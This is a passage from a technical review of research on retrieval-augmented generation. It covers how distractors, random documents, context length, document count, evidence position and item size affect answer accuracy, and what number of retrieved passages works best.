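Here τ is a temperature that controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Suppose the evidence needs at least a share ρ to be useful, and that accuracy is at most a₀ when it gets less. A single distractor can push the evidence below that share if its score exceeds

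b = γ + τ ln((1 − ρ)/ρ)

Other distractors can only reduce the share further. One distractor stays below b with probability Φ(b/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. All N stay below it with probability Φ(b/σ)ᴺ. Expected accuracy is therefore limited by

A ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀)Φ(b/σ)ᴺ

Suppose the evidence's score, b, is two standard deviations above the average distractor's, and the model never answers correctly when a distractor outscores the evidence (a₀ = 0). Accuracy can then be at most .98 with one distractor, .79 with 10, .32 with 50 and .10 with 100. To keep this limit from falling as the number of distractors, N, grows, the evidence's score must rise roughly in line with σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard deviation of the distractors' scores.

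N should count only the distractors that could plausibly score close to the evidence, which Ghaffari and colleagues call the effective distractor count. If the question is about Nigerian winds, another passage about Nigerian winds adds to this count, while a passage about chess titles adds very little. If they are right, 100 unrelated items in a prompt could mislead the model less than five that score close to the evidence.

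Attention in real models doesn't satisfy the assumptions. In Gemma 3 4B, the scores were not normally distributed, and with 100 distractors they weren't independent either. The highest standardised score averaged 2.31 with 20 distractors, 4.18 with 50 and 3.02 with 100, while √(2 ln N) gives 2.45, 2.80 and 3.04. The close match at 100 is partly luck, because the formula is an approximation for very large N, and the maximum of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution averages only about 2.5.

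Ghaffari and colleagues also tested the theory's prediction about behaviour. They gave Gemma 3 4B a sentence stating a secret code, surrounded it with 50 distractor sentences, and asked for the code. Some distractors were decoys that used the same wording as the true sentence but gave a different number. Each accuracy figure below comes from 15 trials, so one answer changes it by .067. The last column shows the accuracy expected from picking at random among the true sentence and its decoys.

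| Decoys among 50 distractors | Accuracy | Picking at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | .67 | .50 |
| 2 | .33 | .33 |
| 3 | .40 | .25 |
| 5 | .07 | .17 |
| 10 | .13 | .09 |
| 20 | .07 | .05 |
| 35 | .07 | .03 |
| 50 | .00 | .02 |

Two decoys cut accuracy by two thirds, even though the total number of distractors stayed at 50. But accuracy remained at 100% with up to 400 sentences of unrelated filler. In this task, the number of confusable items mattered more than the total number of items.

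However, the results are very close to random guessing, possibly because nothing in the prompt identified the right code. If a decoy differs from the true sentence only in the number, even a perfect reader would have to guess. When the distractors gave a "backup code" instead, which the model could tell apart from the real one, accuracy stayed at 100% with 20, 50 and 100 distractors. The decoy test therefore offers little evidence that competition for attention caused the errors.

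A fairer test used 300 records about fictional characters, or about 20,000 tokens, with one correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 answered every question correctly when the distractors were unrelated records. When the distractors were about other characters but had the same format as the record with the answer ("X's castle is Y"), accuracy fell to 88.9% for Claude and 96.7% for GPT-4.1. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant, but over a third of its calls had failed, leaving 36 usable answers in that condition.

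Distractors about characters who shared a surname with the right one lowered scores less, with Claude scoring 100% and GPT-4.1 98.3%. Similar names are therefore not enough to make records easy to confuse. Nobody yet has a reliable way to calculate the effective distractor count in advance. None of these tests used a retriever, so the hard-negative experiment by Jin and colleagues is still better evidence about real search results.

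### The dispute over random documents

Cuconasu and colleagues reported that adding random, unrelated documents raised accuracy by as much as 35%, although related distractors can lower it.

The experiments tested Llama 2 7B, Falcon 7B, MPT 7B and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) on Natural Questions, with the models compressed to 4-bit precision to save memory. Each model was prompted to extract an answer of at most five tokens from the documents, or to reply NO-RES if none of them contained it. Replies were cut off after 15 tokens and counted as correct if they contained a reference answer.

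In the first experiments, the prompt always contained the gold passage. The table shows Llama 2's accuracy when the gold passage came after the other passages, next to the question.

| Passages added | Distractors from Contriever | Random passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .564 | .564 |
| 1 | .428 | .486 |
| 2 | .397 | .503 |
| 4 | .380 | .522 |
| 8 | .375 | .561 |
| 14 | .412 | .586 |
| 18 | .378 | .559 |

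Related distractors greatly reduce accuracy, which is consistent with the later results of Jin and colleagues. The benefit of random passages is much less clear. Adding the first random passage lowered Llama 2's accuracy by 8 points, and its best score with random passages was only 2 points above its score with the gold passage alone. MPT improved more, from .215 to .293 with four random passages. Phi-2 improved slightly with one or two, and Falcon got worse. When the gold passage came first, with the random ones between it and the question, every model except MPT did worse.

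The 35% figure comes from a more realistic experiment, in which Llama 2 received whatever the retriever found. With four retrieved passages, accuracy was .187. Putting 15 random passages before them raised it to .253, a gain of 6.6 percentage points, or 35% relative to a low starting score. Reddit posts and strings of random words also helped. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested retrieving three to five documents and filling the rest of the prompt with random ones.

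Cuconasu and colleagues offered an explanation based on attention. Earlier research had found that models can produce poor output when their attention becomes too concentrated, a condition called entropy collapse. Adding random documents tripled the entropy of the attention weights, so the model spread its attention more widely. The researchers cautioned that this did not settle the matter.

In *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG*, Leto, Bhati and colleagues (2024) found no benefit from adding non-gold documents to gold ones. They tested Mistral 7B on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that have several correct short answers, and measured the percentage of those answers that appeared in the replies. With five gold documents, the score was 50.7. They then ranked the rest of the corpus by similarity to the question, divided it into ten bands, and added five documents from one band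 at a time. Scores fell to between 39.7 and 43.5, whichever band the documents came from.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because Leto and colleagues added the extra documents after the gold ones, where Cuconasu and colleagues had also found that random passages usually hurt. The studies also used different models and tasks.

Leto and colleagues' results also conflict with the finding that close distractors do the most harm. Adding documents from around ranks 5 to 10 gave a score of 49.9, and adding ones from around ranks 95 to 100 gave 49.2, both within the margin of error of the original 50.7. Documents from the broad bands, most of which had little to do with the question, lowered the score far more. This may be because Leto and colleagues excluded only the gold documents, whereas Jin and colleagues also removed anything containing the answer string. Some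 of the close distractors may therefore have contained correct answers, especially since ASQA questions have several.

A replication by Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), *The Powerless Noise*, explains most of the dispute. They first repeated the original experiments with Llama 2 and MPT and got nearly the same results. They then changed the set-up one part at a time, always keeping the gold passage next to the question. The revised version used each model's chat format, allowed replies of up to 100 tokens, and dropped both the five-token limit and the NO-RES option from the instruction. All the results below are for models at 16-bit precision.

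| Reader | Original prompt, gold only | Original prompt, 14 random added | Revised prompt, gold only | Revised prompt, 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | .609 | .610 | .813 | .789 |
| Llama 3 | .146 | .679 | .870 | .851 |
| Mistral | .759 | .724 | .857 | .844 |
| Falcon 3 | .713 | .686 | .857 | .832 |
| Qwen2.5 | .596 | .523 | .871 | .868 |

With the revised prompt, adding 14 random passages no longer helped any of the five models. Revising the prompt raised Llama 2's accuracy by 20 points when the model received only the gold passage, whereas adding 14 random passages to the original prompt had barely changed its accuracy.

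Llama 3's very large gain from random passages with the original prompt was an artefact. With only the gold passage, 73.6% of its replies contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by a copy of the length instruction. Adding random passages made this failure less common. With the chat format and a 15-token limit, many of Llama 2's replies ended before they reached the answer. After Mazuryk and colleagues raised the limit to 100 tokens, random passages still raised its accuracy from .547 to .689, but 51.7% of its wrong replies with the gold passage alone contained NO-RES, an option given in the instruction. The benefit disappeared once they removed that option.

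So the random passages seem to have helped mainly by preventing badly formatted replies and needless refusals. Why extra text has this effect is still unknown. Attention entropy may be involved, but an explanation based on it would have to account for why the benefit disappears when a few words of the instruction change.

In the replication, Qwen2.5 still improved from .761 to .784 with 14 random passages when a different instruction asked for a short answer and told the model to admit when it was unsure. Mazuryk and colleagues tested the revised prompts only with the gold passage present, so nobody has checked the 35% gain under the same conditions. A dissertation from the Indian Statistical Institute, *Reproducing and Analyzing the “Lost in the Middle”* (2026), reports that noise can improve long answers to questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations. It tested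 Llama 2, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5 and used two new scoring methods, so its results are hard to compare with those of the other studies. For a current system with a sensible prompt, there is little reason to add random documents.

### When the evidence is incomplete

Distractors can also do harm when the prompt doesn't contain the answer. The model should then say so, or answer from its training if it can. But related passages can make the prompt seem to contain the answer.

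Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, say that a prompt has sufficient context if someone could use the information in it to give a plausible, definite answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so the test can be used even when nobody knows the right answer. But a passage with a false answer can also count as sufficient context, so having sufficient context is not quite the same as having the gold passages.

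To apply the definition to many prompts, Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as a judge. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. On MuSiQue, whose questions require two to four connected facts, it labeled 55.4% of the prompts as having insufficient context, even though each question comes with 20 supporting snippets. Across three question sets, raising the context limit from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased the share of prompts with sufficient context, and raising it further to 10,000 made almost no difference.

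When the context was insufficient, models gave wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on questions that needed several facts. The larger models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, did very well when the context was sufficient but often answered wrongly when it wasn't. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 often made mistakes or abstained even with sufficient context.

Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers, because the leading models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time without sufficient context. Joren and colleagues got better results by combining the sufficiency label with a measure of the model's confidence. Among the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%.

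Some later models have the opposite problem. Yeh and Li gave Gemma 3 27B a single document with each TriviaQA question and sorted its replies. The "known" columns cover questions that the model had answered correctly without a document.

| Document | Known: correct | Known: wrong | Known: abstained | Unknown: correct | Unknown: wrong | Unknown: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 90.4% | 6.5% | 3.1% | 65.2% | 27.8% | 7.0% |
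| Distracting | 8.5% | 29.7% | 61.8% | 0.7% | 25.1% | 74.2% |
| Random | 1.7% | 0.7% | 97.6% | 0% | 1.9% | 98.1% |

Gemma 3 almost always abstained when given a random document. When given a distracting one, it abstained less often and answered more than a quarter of the questions wrongly. Abstaining is the right choice when the model doesn't know the answer, but a single unhelpful document also kept it from answering most of the questions it could have answered on its own, which is a large fall in b.

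When given a distracting document, the version of Gemma 3 without instruction tuning (training to follow requests) still correctly answered 79.5% of the questions it could answer without documents. With a random document, it answered 89.4%. The knowledge is therefore still in the model, but instruction tuning seems to make it rely on the documents instead. Other models of the same generation relied on the documents less than instruction-tuned Gemma 3 did. With a distracting document, Llama 4 still answered 34.7% of the TriviaQA questions it could answer without documents, and Qwen3-Next answered 48.8%.

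## Does length, document count or position hurt when the evidence is present?

When the prompt already contains all the evidence, extra items can affect accuracy only through g, the reader's accuracy with that evidence. Raising k lengthens the prompt, gives the reader more separate documents to sort through, usually adds more hard negatives, and may move the evidence farther from the question. Researchers have tried to vary one of these factors while holding the others fixed, to find out which ones lower g.

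### Length

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, lengthened short problems that models can often solve. The problems were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), coding exercises (HumanEval) and adding up three variables from a list of 50. Each prompt began with the evidence and ended with the question, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. The wording of the evidence and the question stayed the same.

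The models also had to copy the evidence word for word, which tested whether they could still find it. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, as many as when the problems were short, but its accuracy at solving them was 24.2% lower.

The filler in that test was essays, which might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues tried whitespace instead. One problem gave x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, a model correctly worked out that x2 was 100, but then answered that it did not have the value of x2 and could not find x3. With 30,000 spaces, Llama lost 48 points on the variable task and 7 on GSM8K. Moving the evidence next to the question, with all the spaces before it, still left losses of up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral 7B, so the distance between evidence and question doesn't fully explain the losses.

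A stricter test masked the filler, so the model could not attend to it. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

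Many retrieval prompts are much shorter than this. With 3,750 masked tokens, the losses ranged from 1.7 to 11.3 points.

Du and colleagues summarise their results as drops of 13.9% to 85%, but that range leaves out some milder results. With 30,000 spaces added, GPT-4o lost nothing on the task of adding variables and at most 7 points on the others, while Gemini 2.0 lost at most 3.9 points and gained 6.2 on GSM8K. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on MMLU but no more than 6 on any other task, which looks more like a formatting failure than a general effect of length. Its reported results for coding and for adding variables are identical at every length, so one set is probably a copying error.

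A more serious objection is that whitespace and masking may not be fair substitutes for ordinary text. A model tracks word order by giving each token a position number. Masked filler still takes up position numbers, so the model sees the evidence and then, 30,000 positions later, the question, with nothing in between. Such gaps don't occur in training. Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this by hiding a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of filler and asking for the code. At the longest length, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time when it could see neutral filler, such as random words. When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%.

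On MMLU, the same small model scored 59.1% without filler. At 4,096 tokens it scored 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with that text masked and 36.0% with whitespace. Whitespace lowered the score most, although Du and colleagues chose it because it seemed the least distracting. Both of their controls may therefore exaggerate the harm from length. How much they exaggerate it at 30,000 tokens is unknown, because Liu tested visible neutral text on MMLU only up to about 4,000 tokens. Most of Liu's models were also very small, with at most 3 billion parameters.

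Liu concludes that competition causes the failures that people blame on length. When the filler consisted of other statements about secret codes, accuracy at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens fell to between 11% and 21%. But many of those statements gave a different code for the same river, a flaw shared with the decoy test by Ghaffari and colleagues. The result is therefore better evidence about contradictions than about ordinary distractors. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens where all the other statements were about different things, accuracy stayed at 97% or higher.

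Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, used real text. They cut a window of up to 256 tokens around each answer and put 128-token pieces of unrelated passages in front of it until the context reached the target length. The questions came from SQuAD, where one passage is enough to answer a question, and HotpotQA, where most questions need two. Each figure below is the exact-match score on 200 questions.

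| Model and questions | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SQuAD | .635 | .590 | .595 | .570 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, SQuAD | .545 | .545 | .555 | .520 |
| GPT-4.1, HotpotQA | .575 | .405 | .330 | .305 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, HotpotQA | .505 | .320 | .260 | .260 |

When the prompt grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, GPT-4.1 kept about 90% of its accuracy on SQuAD and 53% of its accuracy on HotpotQA. Dhara and Sheth suggest that the evidence's share of attention is roughly its share of the tokens, and that this reduction applies twice when a question needs two facts. The evidence's share of the tokens fell to an eighth, so accuracy should have fallen to about an eighth of its original level on SQuAD and a sixty-fourth on HotpotQA. The measured losses were much smaller, so attention clearly doesn't spread evenly over the prompt.

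The steep drop on HotpotQA may also have a simpler cause, because unrelated passages make guessing much less reliable. A window around the answer can easily miss the second passage that the question needs. At 256 tokens the model saw only that window, so it could guess a plausible name from it and would often be right. Losing this ability to guess would explain why more than half of GPT-4.1's loss came from the first 256 extra tokens, which would be odd if length were the cause. The experiment also added passages as it added tokens, so it can't separate the effect of length from that of document count.

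Other studies also suggest that longer inputs hurt, but they have similar limits. In *Context Rot* (2025), a report from Chroma, which sells retrieval software, 18 models did worse as inputs grew, although the position of the needed sentence made no notable difference. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that models were usually less accurate at checking claims with 8,000 or 16,000 tokens than with 2,000, even when the prompt contained the gold evidence. Two Qwen3 models instead did worst at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000.

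The losses look much smaller in *Beyond Context Length* (2026), which compares shorter and longer examples of the same task. Scores were 1.1 points lower at the 75th percentile of length than at the 25th when the evidence was close together, and 2.0 points lower when it was scattered. The study did not manipulate length, so the longer examples may also differ in other ways.

### The number of documents

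In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) held the prompt length fixed and changed the number of documents. They started with MuSiQue, whose questions come with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs, and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions come with 10. Only two to four of these, the gold paragraphs, contain the needed facts. Levy and colleagues removed the other paragraphs step by step until only the gold ones remained. Each time, they lengthened the remaining paragraphs with surrounding text from their original Wikipedia pages, to keep the total number of tokens the same and the evidence in about the same place. Prompts averaged roughly 2,400 tokens for MuSiQue and 1,850 for 2WikiMultiHopQA.

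Most models did better with fewer documents, with F1 improving by 5% to 10% on MuSiQue and by 10% to 20% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Smaller versions of the models showed the same pattern more weakly. The exceptions were Qwen2.5 and the older Qwen2, whose scores were similar at every number of documents. Still, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored lower on MuSiQue than Llama 3.3 70B (.45 against .54) when Levy and colleagues supplied only the gold paragraphs, without lengthening them.

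They also sorted the MuSiQue questions by prompt length. These are the F1 scores of Llama 3.1 70B.

| Tokens in the prompt | 2–4 documents | 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | .45 | .44 | .45 | .41 | .40 |
| 2,000–2,500 | .38 | .38 | .35 | .32 | .31 |
| 2,500–3,000 | .37 | .35 | .35 | .30 | .28 |
| Over 3,000 | .30 | .29 | .26 | .28 | .28 |

At each length, the model scored 2 to 9 points lower with 20 documents than with only the gold ones. It also scored lower on longer prompts, but those contain different questions, which may be harder.

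Levy and colleagues suggest two reasons why the same amount of text is harder to use when it comes from more documents: separate documents can overlap or conflict, and the reader has to deal with information spread across several sources. The second reason explains little here, because the needed facts were in the same two to four paragraphs throughout, while the number of sources the reader had to rule out grew. Each new document may bring in different people, places and dates, and the reader has to keep track of which facts belong to which.

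The content of the filler changed too. In the 20-document prompts, most of the filler was paragraphs that the dataset's makers had picked because they resembled the question. In the prompts with only gold documents, all of it came from the same pages as the evidence. That text may be less misleading, and some may even help by repeating a needed fact or making clear whom a sentence is about. So the experiment may partly measure the difference between hard negatives and milder filler.

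A further test fits this suspicion, at least on MuSiQue. When Levy and colleagues used random Wikipedia paragraphs as distractors, the larger models improved on MuSiQue as the number of documents rose, but got much worse on 2WikiMultiHopQA. If the number of documents were harmful in itself, it should have hurt on both datasets. Levy and colleagues think the length of the gold paragraphs may matter, since they are about ten sentences long in MuSiQue and only two in 2WikiMultiHopQA.

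Abstention could also lower F1. The prompt allowed the model to mark a question as unanswerable, which would presumably score zero. If the model did this more often as the number of documents increased, its F1 would fall even if it misread nothing.

*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) instead keeps the count fixed and varies the length. Its tasks required a model to process many separate inputs in one prompt. Padding each input with irrelevant text more than doubled the average length but left success rates about the same. This suggests that the number of inputs mattered more than the number of tokens. The result may not apply to retrieved passages, because the model had to process every input in these tasks but only has to ignore a distractor.

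### The position of the evidence

Position is the easiest of these factors to isolate, because moving a document within a prompt changes neither the prompt's length nor its content. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu and colleagues varied the position of the document containing the answer, using 2,655 questions from Natural Questions. Each prompt had 10, 20 or 30 documents, and exactly one contained the answer. The others were the passages that a dense retriever ranked highest among those without the answer.

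Accuracy was highest when the gold document came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. Moving the gold document from the best position to the worst could lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by more than 20%. The model scored 88.3% when it received the gold document alone and 56.1% with no documents. With 20 or 30 documents and the gold one in the worst position, it scored lower than with no documents.

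One suspected cause of the curve was that the question came last. Most language models process text from left to right, so they can't use the question while processing the documents before it. Liu and colleagues tried putting the question both before and after the text. In an artificial task of looking up one of 300 random keys, this raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy in the worst position from 45.6% to 100%, but in question answering it hardly changed the curve. Training on instructions, which usually come at the start of a prompt, did not explain the curve either, because a version of MPT-30B without such training had one too. The curve did depend on model size. Llama 2 7B did better only when the evidence was near the end of the prompt, while the 13B and 70B versions did better when it was near either end.

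Each prompt in that experiment had one gold document, in a position the researchers chose. Real search results may contain several gold documents or none, and retrievers tend to put the most misleading passages near the top along with the relevant ones. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when both relevant and misleading passages can occupy the favoured positions.

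They first measured how distracting each irrelevant passage was by giving a reader model only the question and that passage, and telling it to reply NO-RESPONSE if the passage did not contain the answer. The distracting effect is 1 minus the probability of that reply. They called passages above 0.8 hard distractors and passages below 0.2 weak ones. Then they placed one gold passage among four distractors and varied its position. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B in percent, averaged over three question sets. Position 5 is closest to the question.

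| Distractors | Gold at 1 | Gold at 2 | Gold at 3 | Gold at 4 | Gold at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four weak | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| Three weak, one hard at 3 | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| Three weak, one hard at 5 | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

When all the distractors were weak, moving the gold passage changed accuracy by at most 3.7 points. Replacing one weak distractor with a hard one lowered accuracy by an average of 6.1 points when the hard one was in the middle and 7.4 when it was next to the question. The positions that help a gold passage also make a hard distractor more harmful.

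For example, one question was when the United States last hosted the Olympics. The gold passage, in position 2, mentioned the 2002 Winter Games in Salt Lake City. A hard distractor listed only the Summer Games, the latest in Atlanta in 1996. The model answered 1996 when the distractor was next to the question and 2002 when it was in the middle.

Cuconasu and colleagues then took the top five passages from real searches, run with a dense retriever and a reranker, and arranged them in five ways. Qwen2.5 7B scored 68.5% in the retriever's order, which put the best-ranked passage farthest from the question. It scored 71.3% in reverse order, 71.0% after random shuffling, and 71.7% when the best-ranked passages were in the positions that had worked best in the controlled test. Llama 3.3 70B scored between 74.3% and 75.5% in all five arrangements. None of the other arrangements differed significantly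 from shuffling with any reader or retriever they used.

Their explanation is that moving the top-ranked passages to a favoured position promotes both evidence and misleading text, and the two effects cancel out. Over 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten passages from the dense retrievers. Position probably matters even less for questions with several gold passages, because one of those passages is likely to be in a good position anyway. However, the tests used only five or ten passages, while Liu and colleagues got their worst results with 20 or 30, so position could still matter in longer lists.

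Liu and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3 on ordinary search results. Going from 20 to 50 passages improved accuracy by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude 1.3, while recall kept rising. They took this as a sign that the models were not using the extra passages well. The number of passages, the prompt length and the number of distractors all increased together, so the small gains may have had little to do with position.

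### The size of each item

A developer can also fill the same prompt with a few long items instead of many short ones. In *LongRAG*, Jiang, Ma and Chen (2024) compared three kinds of unit from Wikipedia: passages of about 130 tokens, whole articles, and groups of linked articles averaging about 6,000 tokens in their tests. Grouping reduced the number of units to search from 22 million to 600,000. Their retriever scored a long unit by comparing the question with each of its 512-token chunks and using the best match.

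Retrieving long units finds the evidence with far fewer items. On Natural Questions, the top passage contained the answer for 52% of questions, and the top group contained it for 72%. At similar token counts, however, short passages contained the answer more often. The first 200 passages (about 28,000 tokens) contained it for 91.3% of questions, compared with 86.3% for four groups (25,000 tokens).

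Jiang and colleagues nevertheless got better answers from the long units. They attribute this to hard negatives, since a retriever that picks 200 separate passages has 200 chances to pick a misleading one. With four groups, GPT-4o reached 62.7% exact match on Natural Questions, scored somewhat more leniently than usual. That is close to the best systems trained specifically for the task.

Retrieving too many long units makes answers worse, as it does with short ones, although long units are sometimes said to avoid this decline. In a test on 200 questions, Jiang and colleagues found that the turning point varied with the kind of unit, coming between 100 and 200 passages, 5 and 10 articles, or 4 and 8 groups. In each case the best prompt had around 30,000 tokens.

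Two other question sets show how much the unit changes the best k. Qasper contains questions about scientific papers, and MultiFieldQA-en contains questions about long documents of several kinds. The passages here had 200 tokens, and the scores are F1 in percent.

| Unit | k | Qasper | MultiFieldQA-en |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | 1 | 15.5 | 38.9 |
| Passage | 10 | 20.6 | 47.3 |
| Passage | 100 | **22.6** | **51.3** |
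| Passage | 200 | 21.9 | 50.9 |
| Whole document | 1 | **26.3** | 49.4 |
| Whole document | 2 | 25.9 | 50.2 |
| Whole document | 5 | 23.9 | **57.5** |
| Whole document | 10 | 21.6 | 56.8 |

On Qasper, the best k was 100 for passages and 1 for whole documents. The decline was steeper with documents, where the score fell 4.7 points between k = 1 and k = 10. Each Qasper question is about a single paper, so once the retriever has found that paper, adding others can only hurt the answer. One whole paper, at roughly 5,000 tokens, also beat 100 passages totalling about 20,000.

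Any recommended k therefore needs to be given with the size of each retrieved unit. In the Natural Questions test, ten passages total about 1,400 tokens, far below the optimum length Jiang and colleagues found, while ten groups total over 60,000, about twice that optimum.

*LongRAG* does not show that item size alone caused the better answers. Changing the item size also changed recall, the number of documents, the kind of distractors and how much of the original text stayed together. The readers also received different instructions. With long prompts, they first wrote a full answer and then shortened it, because asking directly for a short answer often worked less well.

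### Which effects stand on their own

Position is the only one of these factors that researchers have cleanly isolated. Moving the gold passage changes the answers even when the text is otherwise identical. With five or ten real search results, though, the effect is too small and inconsistent for reordering them to be useful.

Length alone hurts under artificial conditions, where tens of thousands of blank or masked tokens make small open models worse at solving problems. There is no equally clean evidence that a few thousand tokens of ordinary, neutral text do much damage, and Liu's results with visible neutral text suggest they may do very little.

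The drop in accuracy from adding documents at a fixed total length is well documented for several models, but it has not been separated from the effect of the kind of text those documents contain. A better test would keep every distracting sentence and change only how the text is divided, for example by presenting the same sentences as 20 titled documents or as four. If accuracy were still lower with 20, the divisions themselves would be the cause. A test of item size would also have to hold recall fixed, which none of these experiments did.

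## Where does the best number lie in question answering and code generation?

Raising k in a working system adds evidence, distractors and length at once, so researchers look for the best k with a sweep, which tests the whole system on the same questions at several values of k. *Understanding the Fundamental Design Decisions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the broadest sweeps, with three readers and six sets of questions and coding problems. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* includes another, which uses CompactDS, a collection of 1.9 billion passages from the web, textbooks, research papers and other sources.

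The table below compares these sweeps with others from 2024 to 2026. BGE and MiniLM are dense retrievers that give each passage a single vector. ColBERT gives each passage many vectors, so it can match individual words in the question. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except that SQuAD scores are F1, scores from Leto and colleagues are the share of reference answers that appear in the reply, and code scores are the share of programs that pass their tests.

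| Study | Task | Retriever | Reader | Item length | k tried | Best k | Scores near the best k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muthyam (2026) | SQuAD, single facts | MiniLM | FLAN-T5-base | 80–140 tokens | 2–5 | 3 | 51 at 2, 54 at 3, 47 at 4 |
| Banerjee and colleagues (2026) | MultiHop-RAG, two to four facts | OpenAI embedding | GPT-5 | 256 tokens | 4–200 | 200 | 74 at 100, 78 at 200 |
| CompactDS (2025) | MMLU Pro, exam questions | Two dense models | Llama 3.1 8B | 256 words | Up to 100 | About 10 | 49 at 3, 53 at 10, then level |
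| CompactDS (2025) | MATH, competition problems | Two dense models | Llama 3.1 8B | 256 words | Up to 100 | About 10 | 55 at 3, 56 at 10, then a fall |
| Zhao and colleagues (2024) | Natural Questions, single facts | OpenAI embedding | GPT-4o-mini | About 150 tokens | 1–40 | 40 | 60 at 10, 62 at 20, 63 at 40 |
| Zhao and colleagues (2024) | HotpotQA, mostly two facts | OpenAI embedding | Llama 2 13B | About 150 tokens | 1–20 | 10 | 42 at 5, 44 at 10, 43 at 20 |
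| Leto and colleagues (2024) | Natural Questions | BGE | Mistral 7B | Not given | 1–100 | 20 | 57 at 10, 61 at 20, 60 at 100 |
| Leto and colleagues (2024) | Natural Questions | ColBERT | Mistral 7B | Not given | 1–100 | 10 | 62 at 5, 64 at 10, 63 at 20 |
| Leto and colleagues (2024) | ASQA, long answers | ColBERT | Mistral 7B | About 100 words | 1–100 | 10 | 40 at 5, 42 at 10, 41 at 20 |
| Leto and colleagues (2024) | QAMPARI, lists | ColBERT | Mistral 7B | About 100 words | 1–100 | 20 | 30 at 10, 31 at 20, 24 at 100 |
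| Zhao and colleagues (2024) | PNE, code | OpenAI embedding | GPT-4o-mini | About 300 tokens | 1–20 | 16 | Significantly above k = 1 |
| Zhao and colleagues (2024) | DS1000, code | OpenAI embedding | GPT-4o-mini | About 300 tokens | 1–20 | Near the low end | Falls from about 45 to 35 |

The best number of retrieved items ranges from 3 to 200, but doubling or halving it usually lowers the score by only a point or two.

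### Is the answer 5 to 10?

Zhao and colleagues recommend 5 to 10 passages for question answering. They tested 2,000 questions from each of three datasets and counted an answer as correct if it contained a reference answer. The table shows accuracy in percent. Llama 2 can read only 4,096 tokens, so its results stop at k = 20.

| Reader and questions | k = 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
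| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 49.5 | 58.7 | 60.2 | 61.8 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 77.9 | 82.3 | 84.1 | 85.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 41.3 | 46.4 | 49.4 | 50.0 | 52.4 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 42.7 | 52.5 | 54.3 | 54.5 | 54.9 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 74.0 | 78.9 | 81.8 | 82.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 34.6 | 40.7 | 42.3 | 42.7 | 43.8 |
| Llama 2 13B, Natural Questions | 43.5 | 54.4 | 55.9 | 54.6 | – |
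| Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | 73.2 | 80.1 | 82.5 | 83.5 | – |
| Llama 2 13B, HotpotQA | 35.4 | 41.5 | 44.3 | 42.9 | – |

Both GPT models did best at or near k = 40, the largest value tested, although the curves flatten between k = 5 and k = 10.

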